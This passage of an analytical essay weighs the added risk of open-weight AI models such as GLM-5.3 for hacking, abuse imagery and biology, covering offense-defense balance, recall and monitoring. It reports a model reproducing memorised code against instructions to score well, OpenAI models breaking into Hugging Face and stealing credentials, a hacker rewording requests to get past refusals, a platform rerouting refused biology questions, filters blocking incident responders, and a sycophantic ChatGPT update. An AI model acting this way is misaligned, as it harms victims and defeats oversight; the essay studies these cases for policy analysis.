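Irregular, a security company, got a similar but more modest result in October. It ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, based on real incidents, that required the model to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on each other and recover when something failed. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. In those three, it used one compromised program to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools to extract the data. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled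 tests, researchers say* (2026).

Nearly matching Mythos Preview is compatible with completing only three of 13 attacks, because Anthropic compared the models at building exploits, while Irregular tested whole intrusions, in which an exploit is one step among many. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 had also lagged less on single skills than on long attacks.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to. A model that remembers the original can spot a planted flaw by comparison, but a real attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean version to compare against. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so this problem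 casts doubt on the absolute scores more than on the ranking.

Two government bodies broadly support the ranking. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues noted. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

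This makes Stanford HAI's judgment of low marginal risk out of date for hacking. Before September 2026, a criminal who wanted help at the level of Mythos Preview had to gain access to a restricted program or defeat the safeguards of a strong closed model. Now the criminal can download a model that nearly matches Mythos Preview. The tests don't measure how many more attacks this causes, and Litvak's study of public hacking tools also left that question open.

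### Who can afford to use them

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in April 2026 that their lag behind closed models and the cost of computing limit who benefits from them. His argument has considerable merit, since the open models that did best in these tests need data-center chips. Governments are among the attackers best able to pay for such hardware, but they already have skilled hackers and may gain the least.

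But an attacker doesn't need to own the hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers, and anyone with a payment card can rent time on a hosted model cheaply. AISI estimated that a full-length run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Harder work costs more, but not much more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

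Cheap access is usually less private, however, because a hosting company can monitor its customers and ban them. An attacker who wants privacy has to buy or rent whole machines and run the model without help. Lambert's point about cost therefore applies more strongly to private use than to use in general.

An attacker may prefer a weaker model that nobody monitors to a stronger one that could get the account banned, so the size of the lag between open and closed models doesn't settle how much open weights add. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. In this scenario, a criminal directs a team of agents that break into networks, stay there and spread, and checks on them only occasionally. Saxe was writing about GLM-5.2, which was well behind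 the best closed models.

Criminal groups with some money and skill probably gain the most from open weights, because they can rent a few servers and recognize when an agent has gone wrong, while a beginner may be unable to do either.

Smaller models could widen that group. Qwen3.8 27B already runs on a laptop, although its scores on general tests are poor evidence of hacking skill. The lighter version of GLM-5.3 is more direct evidence that building serious exploits doesn't require a developer's biggest model. Lawfare forecasts that the trend will go much further and recommends that governments prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer. Nobody has demonstrated such a model yet. If the forecast comes true, computing costs will have delayed the spread of this ability but not prevented it.

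### Where the added harm is clearest

Neither lag nor cost offers much protection against sexual imagery made without consent. Stanford HAI concluded that open models already posed a considerable marginal risk in this area in early 2024, the opposite of its conclusion about the search for software flaws.

People had long used Photoshop to make sexualized images of real people, and one Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 such images of women. Open image models also let people fine-tune a model on a particular person. Once someone shares the fine-tuned version, people with no technical skill can use it. The developer of a closed image service can block requests for these images, while users of an open model can easily get around its restrictions. Many of the models run on a phone or an ordinary laptop. By 2024 there were several documented cases with real victims.

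Synthetic images of child sexual abuse are the gravest example. Modified open image models are the main tool for making them. Investigators may have to work out whether a picture shows a real child who needs rescue, and Stanford HAI warned that the volume of generated material could overwhelm the police.

Hacking differs from generating abuse images in ways that affect marginal risk. A model used to break into networks becomes less useful as defenses improve, but an old image model can still produce abuse images because it has no defenses to beat. Programmers also need hacking knowledge to protect their own systems, whereas nobody needs to produce abuse images to prevent them. There is nothing to patch against abuse images, though platforms can take them down. According to the paper, police and websites could feasibly go after people who distribute models specially adapted for abuse, but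 stopping the spread of the underlying image models is not feasible.

Of the misuses here, this one has the most direct evidence that open weights caused harm that would have been harder to cause with closed services. It has little to do with how advanced the models are, so a rule restricting only the most capable releases would miss it.

### The moving baseline

Image models also show a weakness in the idea of marginal risk. Once a model that can produce abuse images is public, the next one adds very little risk because offenders already have what they need. Almost every release after the first therefore looks harmless compared with what was available the day before, even though the harm continues.

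The effect is more gradual with hacking. Suppose ten developers publish open models in turn, each 5% more capable than the last. Each developer can truthfully claim to have changed little, but the tenth model is 63% more capable than the best open model at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), and nobody had to justify an increase of that size.

Recent scores partly fit this pattern. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 8 percentage points, which is easy to present as a modest step. If Z.AI's own figure is comparable with the government ones, GLM-5.3 then beat Kimi K3 by about 22 points, for a total increase of about 30 points in less than three months. OpenAI used the same kind of reasoning in its study of gpt-oss, noting that the model would not substantially advance what other open models could do in biology.

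If two developers plan to publish equally capable models in the same week, each can point to the other's model and claim that its own adds no marginal risk.

Defenders of the method reply that a baseline has to include what already exists, because a developer deciding whether to publish can change only what happens next. If thousands of people already have GLM-5.2, withholding another model of the same ability protects nobody and deprives honest users of whatever else the new model does well. Counting all the progress since 2023 against the latest release would also blame one developer for what others did.

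This reply is right about a single release but not about a policy on releases. A government considering rules for open models is deciding on the whole series, so it should compare a future with all those releases to one without them. The reply also assumes that each developer chooses independently, but companies watch one another, and a release that adds little risk itself can still make the next company more willing to publish.

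A fixed threshold avoids the drift because it doesn't move when other companies release similar models. OpenAI used one, its "High" danger level, when it assessed gpt-oss, which it also compared with o3. But once another developer publishes a model above the threshold, a company that holds back its own may protect no one and lose customers, and it will be tempted to drop the rule.

Publishers of hacking tools never settled on a baseline for measuring added risk either. Metasploit grew one exploit at a time, and each addition could look trivial when the flaw was already public. Open models improve in larger steps, and the starting date for the comparison matters more. GLM-5.3 gave attackers substantial further help with what they were already doing, if the baseline is Kimi K3, which came out a month earlier. Compared with the open models of February 2024, when Stanford HAI knew of no criminal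 who had used one to find software flaws, it gave them an ability that previously took an expert.

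## Attack and defense: who gains more from a freely available model

GLM-5.3 helps anyone who downloads it, whether they want to break into a network or protect one. Attackers gained a good deal from its release, but security teams got the model on the same day. If those teams can use it to fix vulnerable software quickly enough, the release may do little lasting damage and could even leave software safer.

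Scholars of international relations call this the offense-defense balance. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe defined it in 2019 as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". The idea comes from the study of weapons such as the machine gun. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) extended it to publishing and asked when public knowledge helps attackers more than the people they attack.

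### What tips the balance

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Researchers who published similar models replied that security through obscurity doesn't work. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these lessons might hold only for software, so they listed the factors that determine whether releasing a model helps attackers or defenders more.

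How much attackers gain from publication depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A government may employ people who could do the research themselves, and a teenager may not be able to understand it. Publication helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", where people can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model, including most criminal groups.

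Shevlane and Dafoe did not accept the common excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They told researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, each release would look harmless compared with the one before.

Defenders also need to be able to use the knowledge, but they need a fix as well. Somebody has to work on the problem, a good solution has to exist, and it has to reach everyone at risk at a bearable cost. Shevlane and Dafoe compared several fields on these points:

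| What someone publishes | Is there a good fix? | How the fix spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Mostly by automatic update |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up master keys | Someone changes the locks by hand |
| Better drone hardware | No cheap one, since a drone can approach from any side | Site by site |
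| How to make a new virus | Sometimes a vaccine, but still none for HIV | Person by person |
| How to enrich uranium | None | Nothing to spread |

They also asked how easily knowledge for attack turns into knowledge for defense. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. In hacking the two are much closer, and knowledge for defense can also help attackers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Z.AI had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, which is a defender's skill, but had not intended its score at exploiting them to more than double its predecessor's.

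Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that attacks using AI often exploit people instead of code. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognizing each other by voice.

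A hacking model is a harder case than that reasoning suggests, even though its targets are programs, which can be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe's favorable verdict on software was about publishing a single flaw, which a single patch removes. A model that finds flaws creates a need for many patches, from people who were often already behind on patching.

### How speed changes the race

A small calculation shows what happens when the search for flaws gets faster. It is an illustration, and the rates in it are invented.

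Suppose a program contains one serious flaw. Attackers find it at a rate *a* and defenders at a rate *d*. The two sides search independently, and each side's daily chance of finding the flaw stays constant. At a rate of 0.2 a year, a side searching alone would need five years on average. Assume for now that defenders repair the flaw as soon as they find it.

Users are then in danger only if the attackers get there first, which has probability *a*/(*a* + *d*). After that, the defenders still need 1/*d* years on average, because at a constant rate the time they have already spent searching brings them no closer. The expected time that the flaw spends in the attackers' hands is the product of the two:

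*a*/(*a* + *d*) × 1/*d* = *a*/(*d*(*a* + *d*))

| Who gets a model that searches five times faster | *a* | *d* | Expected time in attackers' hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 years |
| Both sides | 1 | 1 | 0.5 years |
| Defenders only | 0.2 | 1 | 0.17 years |
| Attackers only | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 years |

When both sides speed up equally, attackers still win the race half the time, but their advantage then lasts an average of one year instead of five. (The table's figures are half as long because they also count the races attackers lose, as zero.) This is probably the best simple argument for giving everyone the same model, though keeping it from attackers would be better still if that were possible. The worst result comes when attackers adopt the model and defenders don't. This can easily happen after an open release, because downloading a model is easier than getting a hospital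 to use it.

Which side benefits can also change over time, which the averages don't show. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe used simple models of invasions and software hacking. In these models, extra effort by both sides favors attackers while the total is low and defenders once it is high.

The invented flaw behaves the same way. One year after the program's release, the chance that attackers know about the flaw and defenders don't is (1 − e^(−*a*)) × e^(−*d*). This chance is 2% if both rates are 0.02 a year, 15% if they are 0.2, 23% if they are 1, and below 1% if they are 5. A new searcher mostly finds flaws that nobody else knows when hardly anyone is looking, but once everyone searches thoroughly, defenders have already found nearly everything an attacker could use.

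So the fivefold speed-up shortens the flaw's lifetime on average but makes the first year more dangerous. If real software is still on the rising part of that curve, the danger will grow before it shrinks. Nobody has good estimates of the real rates. The two sides also may not search independently, since two copies of one model will tend to notice the same mistakes, which favors whoever runs it first.

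### The weeks after a patch

After defenders find a flaw and release a patch, users still have to install it, and the patch shows attackers where to look. Suppose most users take three weeks to install it. If writing an exploit takes a month, those users are protected in time. If a model writes it in two days, they are exposed for 19 days.

A device that nobody updates, such as an old security camera, fares worse. Its owner gains nothing when a defender finds the flaw and publishes a patch, because the device never receives the patch and attackers can learn about the flaw from it. The device is safe until either side finds the flaw, which takes 1/(*a* + *d*) years on average. At the original rates that is 2.5 years. It drops to six months if both sides search five times faster, and to ten months if only the defenders do, so better defense can make the device less safe.

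Gallagher, a specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert*, expected cheap open-weight attack tools to do the most damage to industrial equipment, networked cameras, door controls and heating systems, whose owners rarely patch them and may not know they have them. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) forecast in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws.

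### A head start for defenders

Anthropic tried to speed up only the defenders. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it set up Project Glasswing instead of putting the model on sale. The project gave a coalition of large technology and security firms access to the model to look for flaws in their own and other widely used software. According to Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, the model had by then found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Fasano and colleagues reported in September that the project's total had passed 10,000 flaws in critical software.

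If these flaws have been repaired, attackers have lost a large number of flaws to exploit. But the figure counts discoveries, and a discovery protects users only after a maintainer has written a patch and owners have installed it. The figure also comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to show that restricted access works.

The head start lasted about 20 weeks, until Z.AI put GLM-5.3's weights online in late August. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The 20-week gap fits general estimates of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. A defender who gets early access to a closed model can therefore expect a few months, perhaps half a year, before a comparable open model is available. A browser maker can do a lot in that time, but a water company with 20-year-old controllers probably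 can't.

Coalitions also leave people out. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.AI argued advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams instead of staying with a few closed-model companies and their partners. This complaint is fair because Heartbleed and Log4Shell were both in free libraries with few maintainers, and such projects are the least likely to have a contact at a large AI company.

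Z.AI also gave defenders a head start, but a much shorter one. It held back the weights for two weeks, during which selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports Z.AI's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.AI called the release an "open shield" and acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model afterwards.

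Two weeks is enough time to test a model and perhaps to warn some maintainers. Log4j's maintainers needed about that long to write a first fix for one flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic have no fixed end date for their restrictions, and require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.AI seems to have published the weights of the lighter GLM-5.3 Flash while it was still holding back the full version, so anyone could have used the lighter model to start building exploits early.

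Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product, and its own models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

### When the safeguards stopped the defenders

The investigation of that break-in is the best-known case of an open model helping a defender when closed ones would not. The intruding models had uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran their code on a Hugging Face server. The models then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. An AI system that sorts the company's security alerts flagged the intrusion, and staff had to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

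According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff asked commercial models to analyze the log, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The blocked models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another DeepLearning.AI article. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, so no stolen credentials had to be sent outside the company. They finished in hours what would usually take days. Sherman (2026) pointed out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open model helped to deal with damage done by an American model.

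Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a reason to tell this story. But the company wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an emergency.

A developer could deal with the refusals without releasing the model's weights, by registering incident responders in advance and relaxing the filters for them. This would help organisations that sign up before an attack, but not a company that reasonably refuses to send its passwords to an outside server during a break-in.

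Meanwhile, similar safeguards had failed to stop an attacker. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, which obtained the hacker's working files, found that he often gave only vague instructions and left the models to find weaknesses and write the exploits. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a breach of its rules and Opus flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request more mildly and repeated his claim that he had permission to test the target.

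So the filters blocked a victim who submitted raw evidence and let through a criminal with a plausible story. The two cases involved different models, possibly with months of work on safeguards between them. But Uren's explanation applies to both: nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing who is asking and why. Filters that rely only on the text will make both kinds of mistake, and tightening them to catch more criminals will block more investigators.

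Saxe thinks closed models also deterred attackers because the developer's logs could later reveal their methods and targets. On this view, GLM-5.2 removed that deterrent just as defenders were being denied the strongest closed model. The deterrent evidently did not work on the man in Addis Ababa, who gave away his identity by editing his résumé on a server he was attacking from. Saxe wants governments to worry less about keeping models from attackers and more about getting defenders to use them, even if some attackers also gain access to the closed models. In the invented example, that means accepting a higher *a* in exchange for a higher *d*. This is worthwhile only if defenders adopt the tools, and Saxe concedes that the security products they would need mostly don't exist yet.

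Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, is more optimistic and says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated. Delangue's point applies well to a large platform, where one team can repair one system for everyone who uses it, but a town with a hundred unpatched cameras has no such team.

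### Turning Firefox's patches into attacks

Epoch AI's autumn experiments with Firefox measured the danger of the "patch gap", the interval between the release of a fix and its installation by users. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, puts security fixes into its public source code before it ships the version containing them. It labels these fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out the details of the flaw (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*).

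In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman, Barry and their co-workers (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a current version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day of its release. They told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then left it to work alone. The model had to recognize which innocent-looking changes concerned security, choose a flaw and build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who simply opened it.

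The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the limit was 48. In one case, the model found a way to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the target file. It worked through crashes and abandoned ideas until it had linked several flaws into a complete attack.

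At $1,000, an attack that steals saved passwords is cheap, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. A criminal starting from nothing would also pay some of that cost, at least until someone shared a working setup. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also pointed out that an attacker still has to get people to visit the page.

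The researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome, but the model failed against it. They warned against concluding much from this, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Still, the result suggests that a well-defended program can resist a tool that beats a similar program six times out of six.

The work also helped defenders. Every attack on the latest Firefox versions had relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. That one patch disrupted several attacks, and the next attacker will have to find a replacement for the flaw.

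The researchers recommend keeping security fixes private until release and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week, but if a model can turn a published fix into an attack in two days, attackers could still have up to five days before users get the update. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects because, even briefly, it gives up some of the public review that was supposed to make open code safer. Open-weight models may therefore make open-source software a little less open.

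Closed software may soon face the same threat. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update fixed from the compiled program alone. Ament and colleagues had not tried this with open models but expected the threat to grow. They made no claim about the overall balance between offense and defense. Their experiment could not settle it, because it measured how fast an attacker can use a patch and included no defender running the same model.

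### Lambert's prediction and the October disclosures

Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that if GLM-5.3 had sharply favored attackers, some sign of it should have appeared after August. He wrote that the model had been public for more than a month and little seemed to have changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos itself had leaked in April. There would have been more break-ins, but as an acceleration of what was already happening. Lambert expected events to disprove the warnings about open weights, which were in effect testable predictions.

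At that point nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, as Blanco also noted. This is some evidence that the model had not been used for one, but it is weaker than it may seem, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims often discover a break-in months later. Even victims who discover it promptly may not learn which model the intruder used. In its first report, Hugging Face could not say whether its attacker had run on a jailbroken closed model or an open one. It found out only because OpenAI came forward, which criminals are unlikely to do.

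Earlier, in August, researchers at a company called Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. But "open-source" may describe only the program that directs the agents, which can send its requests to a closed model.

Later in October, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in popular software that people began calling the month "Black October". One flaw was known as PHP2Shell, and another affected GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were strained. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals, and hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars.

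Lambert treated the wave of disclosures as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialize. He did not tie any of these events to an open model, and he noted that cryptocurrency firms had a long history of thefts before AI. The disclosures alone don't show that attackers are gaining, because a disclosure usually means that someone found a flaw and reported it, as defenders with better tools should. But defenders then have to install each patch before attackers exploit the flaw, and a few hundred disclosures at once can exhaust the people doing that work.

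On 25 October, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert (2026) asked whether the two of them had been wrong. Five days later he largely stood by the earlier post but was "nervous about it", and stressed that he was not a security expert. He still thought some warnings had been exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster". But he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains software.

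Lambert's revision is narrower than the headline suggests. He had predicted that there would be no catastrophe, and by 30 October nobody could trace one to open weights. But he had underrated the cost of preventing one. A count of successful attacks misses this cost, because it excludes a company that spends its autumn on emergency patches against attackers' new tools and loses no data.

### Biology has no patch

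Every defense so far has depended on a fix that somebody can write in days or weeks, but in biology there may be no fix. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of HIV, which scientists identified in the early 1980s and which still has no vaccine.

Even successful vaccine development is slow by the standards of software. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. Regulators first authorized a thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine that December, in record time. Nearly all of those 11 months went on trials and manufacturing, and getting the vaccine to people around the world took much longer. A model that designed vaccines five times faster would have saved perhaps a day or two.

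Searching for threats before attackers do also works badly in biology. If Glasswing's partners find 10,000 flaws in software, maintainers can patch them, but if biologists used a model to find 10,000 dangerous viruses, they would have no way to vaccinate everyone against them. A list of those viruses would be far more useful to an attacker than to a health ministry.

Some defenses work against many diseases at once, such as good ventilation, masks and testing sewage for new pathogens. Like the bunker in Shevlane and Dafoe's example, these defenses don't require detailed knowledge of the weapon, so a downloadable model that supplies such knowledge adds little to them. The closest thing to a software patch is probably screening by companies that make DNA to order. These companies can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, and a new entry protects everyone who depends on that company.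 But an attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen.

The premise that defenders cannot repair the targets in time is therefore strong in biology. In hacking, it depends on the target. The premise is true of equipment that nobody updates, but for a browser that updates every week, it is true only for a few days at a time.

Biological attackers are slow too, which offsets some of the slowness of defense, and there is much less evidence that open models give them real help. But misjudging the risk would take longer to correct in biology. If releasing GLM-5.3 proved to be a mistake, maintainers could respond by working through a backlog of patches. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the equivalent work would take a year or more while the disease spread.

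## Recall, monitoring and responsibility after release

If a release turns out to be a mistake, the developer of an open-weight model can do little about it. The developer can't withdraw the model, observe what people do with it, or hold a user to account for causing harm. The developer of a closed model has all three powers to some extent, and the author of an open-source program has almost none of them:

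| | Closed model | Open-source program | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw it | The developer switches it off or restores an older version | Nobody can delete the copies | Nobody can delete the copies |
| Observe its use | The developer keeps logs | Nobody, unless the program reports back | Nobody, unless a hosting company keeps logs |
| Hold a user to account | The developer bans the account and can give evidence to the police | The police have to find the user some other way | The police have to find the user some other way |

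So these powers are a real loss compared with a closed model, but compared with open-source software nothing has changed.

For a long time, a company that sold closed software on a disk couldn't see how buyers used it or take it back, so publishing the source code gave up very little control. A closed AI model runs as a service, which its developer can monitor and withdraw, so publishing the weights gives up much more. Some other software has become a service too. People who run their own email server avoid the abuse checks of a provider like Google, and free programs for doing this have existed for decades. This has caused little alarm, partly because everyone else can block a server that sends spam.

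Whether to compare open-weight models with closed models or with open-source software depends on the decision being made. A developer that already offers a model through an API and is considering publishing the weights should compare the release with the closed model, because that is the alternative. A legislator who wants to know whether society can live with a powerful technology that nobody can recall should look at software, where the law has mostly relied on punishing misuse and repairing its targets. But programmers managed without the powers lost on release because people could usually repair the damage, so the software comparison does not show that those powers are unimportant.

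### Taking a model back

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began restoring the older version on 28 April. Users did not have to install anything or know there was a problem.

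OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published that August. Casper and colleagues contrast the two releases and report that people download the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month. That figure probably overstates the number of users, since automated systems often download the same files repeatedly. But even one surviving copy is enough to make a recall fail. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that after release the company cannot add protections or revoke access if attackers retrain the models.

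If gpt-oss had been the model that flattered users, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, and many businesses would have switched to it, though some individuals might not have. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 to make way for GPT-5, so many people objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A company that can withdraw a model can protect users from a bad version, but it can also take away one they like or depend on.

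Open-source programmers have long seen withdrawal as a danger. In March 2016, a programmer who had quarrelled with npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, deleted his work from it. One of the deleted packages was only 11 lines long, but thousands of projects that relied on it could no longer be built. npm restored the package and then made it much harder for authors to delete anything that others used. That rule was sensible for ordinary software, but a developer who had published a dangerous model would want nearly the opposite.

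Limiting who can download the weights doesn't reliably keep a recall possible. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted a file-sharing link to the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model stayed in circulation. Tse and colleagues list controlled downloads for approved users among the alternatives to full release. The LLaMA leak suggests that this works only while every approved user keeps the weights private. Users who access a model through an API never receive the weights, so they can leak only its answers.

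### Five biology cases that monitoring revealed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes some of the misuse the company had found on its own service since December 2025. It includes five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. Anthropic knew of no private firm that had published evidence of this kind before.

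One case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that affected how well it spread and escaped the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. Although the filter had blocked every related exchange, this mismatch led Anthropic to investigate further.

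The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that stored none of the conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform, helped take down the relays, and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

Research like this can lead to a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Anthropic did not accuse the scientists of intending harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The case is therefore good evidence that monitoring can uncover work a government might want to know about, but it isn't evidence of a weapons program.

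In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models had limited the researcher to its weakest ones, and the company judged that their help was mostly clerical. The investigators understood the project by reading the messages as a whole and seeing that the account's owner had taken steps to stay anonymous.

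If these scientists had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no filter would have alerted anyone and no outside company would have had a record of the conversations. Investigators might still have learned of the work from an informant, an inspection or an order for materials, but not from the model's developer.

A case from the weapons section of the same disclosure comes close to showing this. A user Anthropic linked to Chinese military research used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defenses and ran a separate model on an internal network. Anthropic knew about the second model because the user connected it to the software. That model's developer presumably knew nothing about this use.

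### How much monitoring misses

The operator of the blocked platform was back within days, and within weeks was using new identities to continue developing it. The platform's customers still reached Claude through partners that kept no data. Its developers also changed the platform to send more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. A platform like this could just as easily send those questions to an open-weight model on its own servers, so a strict closed developer may see less of the worst activity as open models improve.

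Anthropic's biology filter also let through most of the research in the two of the five cases that involved venoms and toxins, because the company had designed it to stop beginners from making known weapons. A filter can't detect whether a scientist is redesigning a toxin to make a painkiller or a poison. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

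Developers can also copy a closed model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers and training their own models to imitate them, which is called distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by Alibaba, which publishes the open-weight Qwen models. Claude's safeguards do not pass to a model trained this way. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned accounts, but it could not recall the answers Alibaba had already collected.

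All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose the cases, is the only party able to check the logs, and gains if readers conclude that monitoring is valuable. But the disclosure is more believable because it includes much that is awkward for the company, such as the operator's quick return and the toxin research that its filter let through.

### The privacy cost

Monitoring works only if someone stores the conversations and can read them. Anthropic concluded that offering its strongest biological capabilities safely requires storing data and checking who its users are and where they work. A private company may therefore hold a scientist's unpublished research plan, judge it suspicious and pass information to a government, even if the research is legal.

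A company can also monitor people who did not choose its service. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Those customers included an engineer whose requests exposed working passwords for several large Chinese companies, and people building a case management system for a Chinese police force. They thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model, but Anthropic received their data.

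A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers so that its patients' records never leave the building. The same privacy would protect someone planning an attack. Governments eventually accepted a similar risk with PGP, an encryption program, for the sake of everyone else's privacy. But the case for accepting the risk is weaker for a model that can provide dangerous knowledge, because it can teach users how to do harm as well as keep their plans private, while PGP can only hide what they already know how to do.

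### Who answers for the harm

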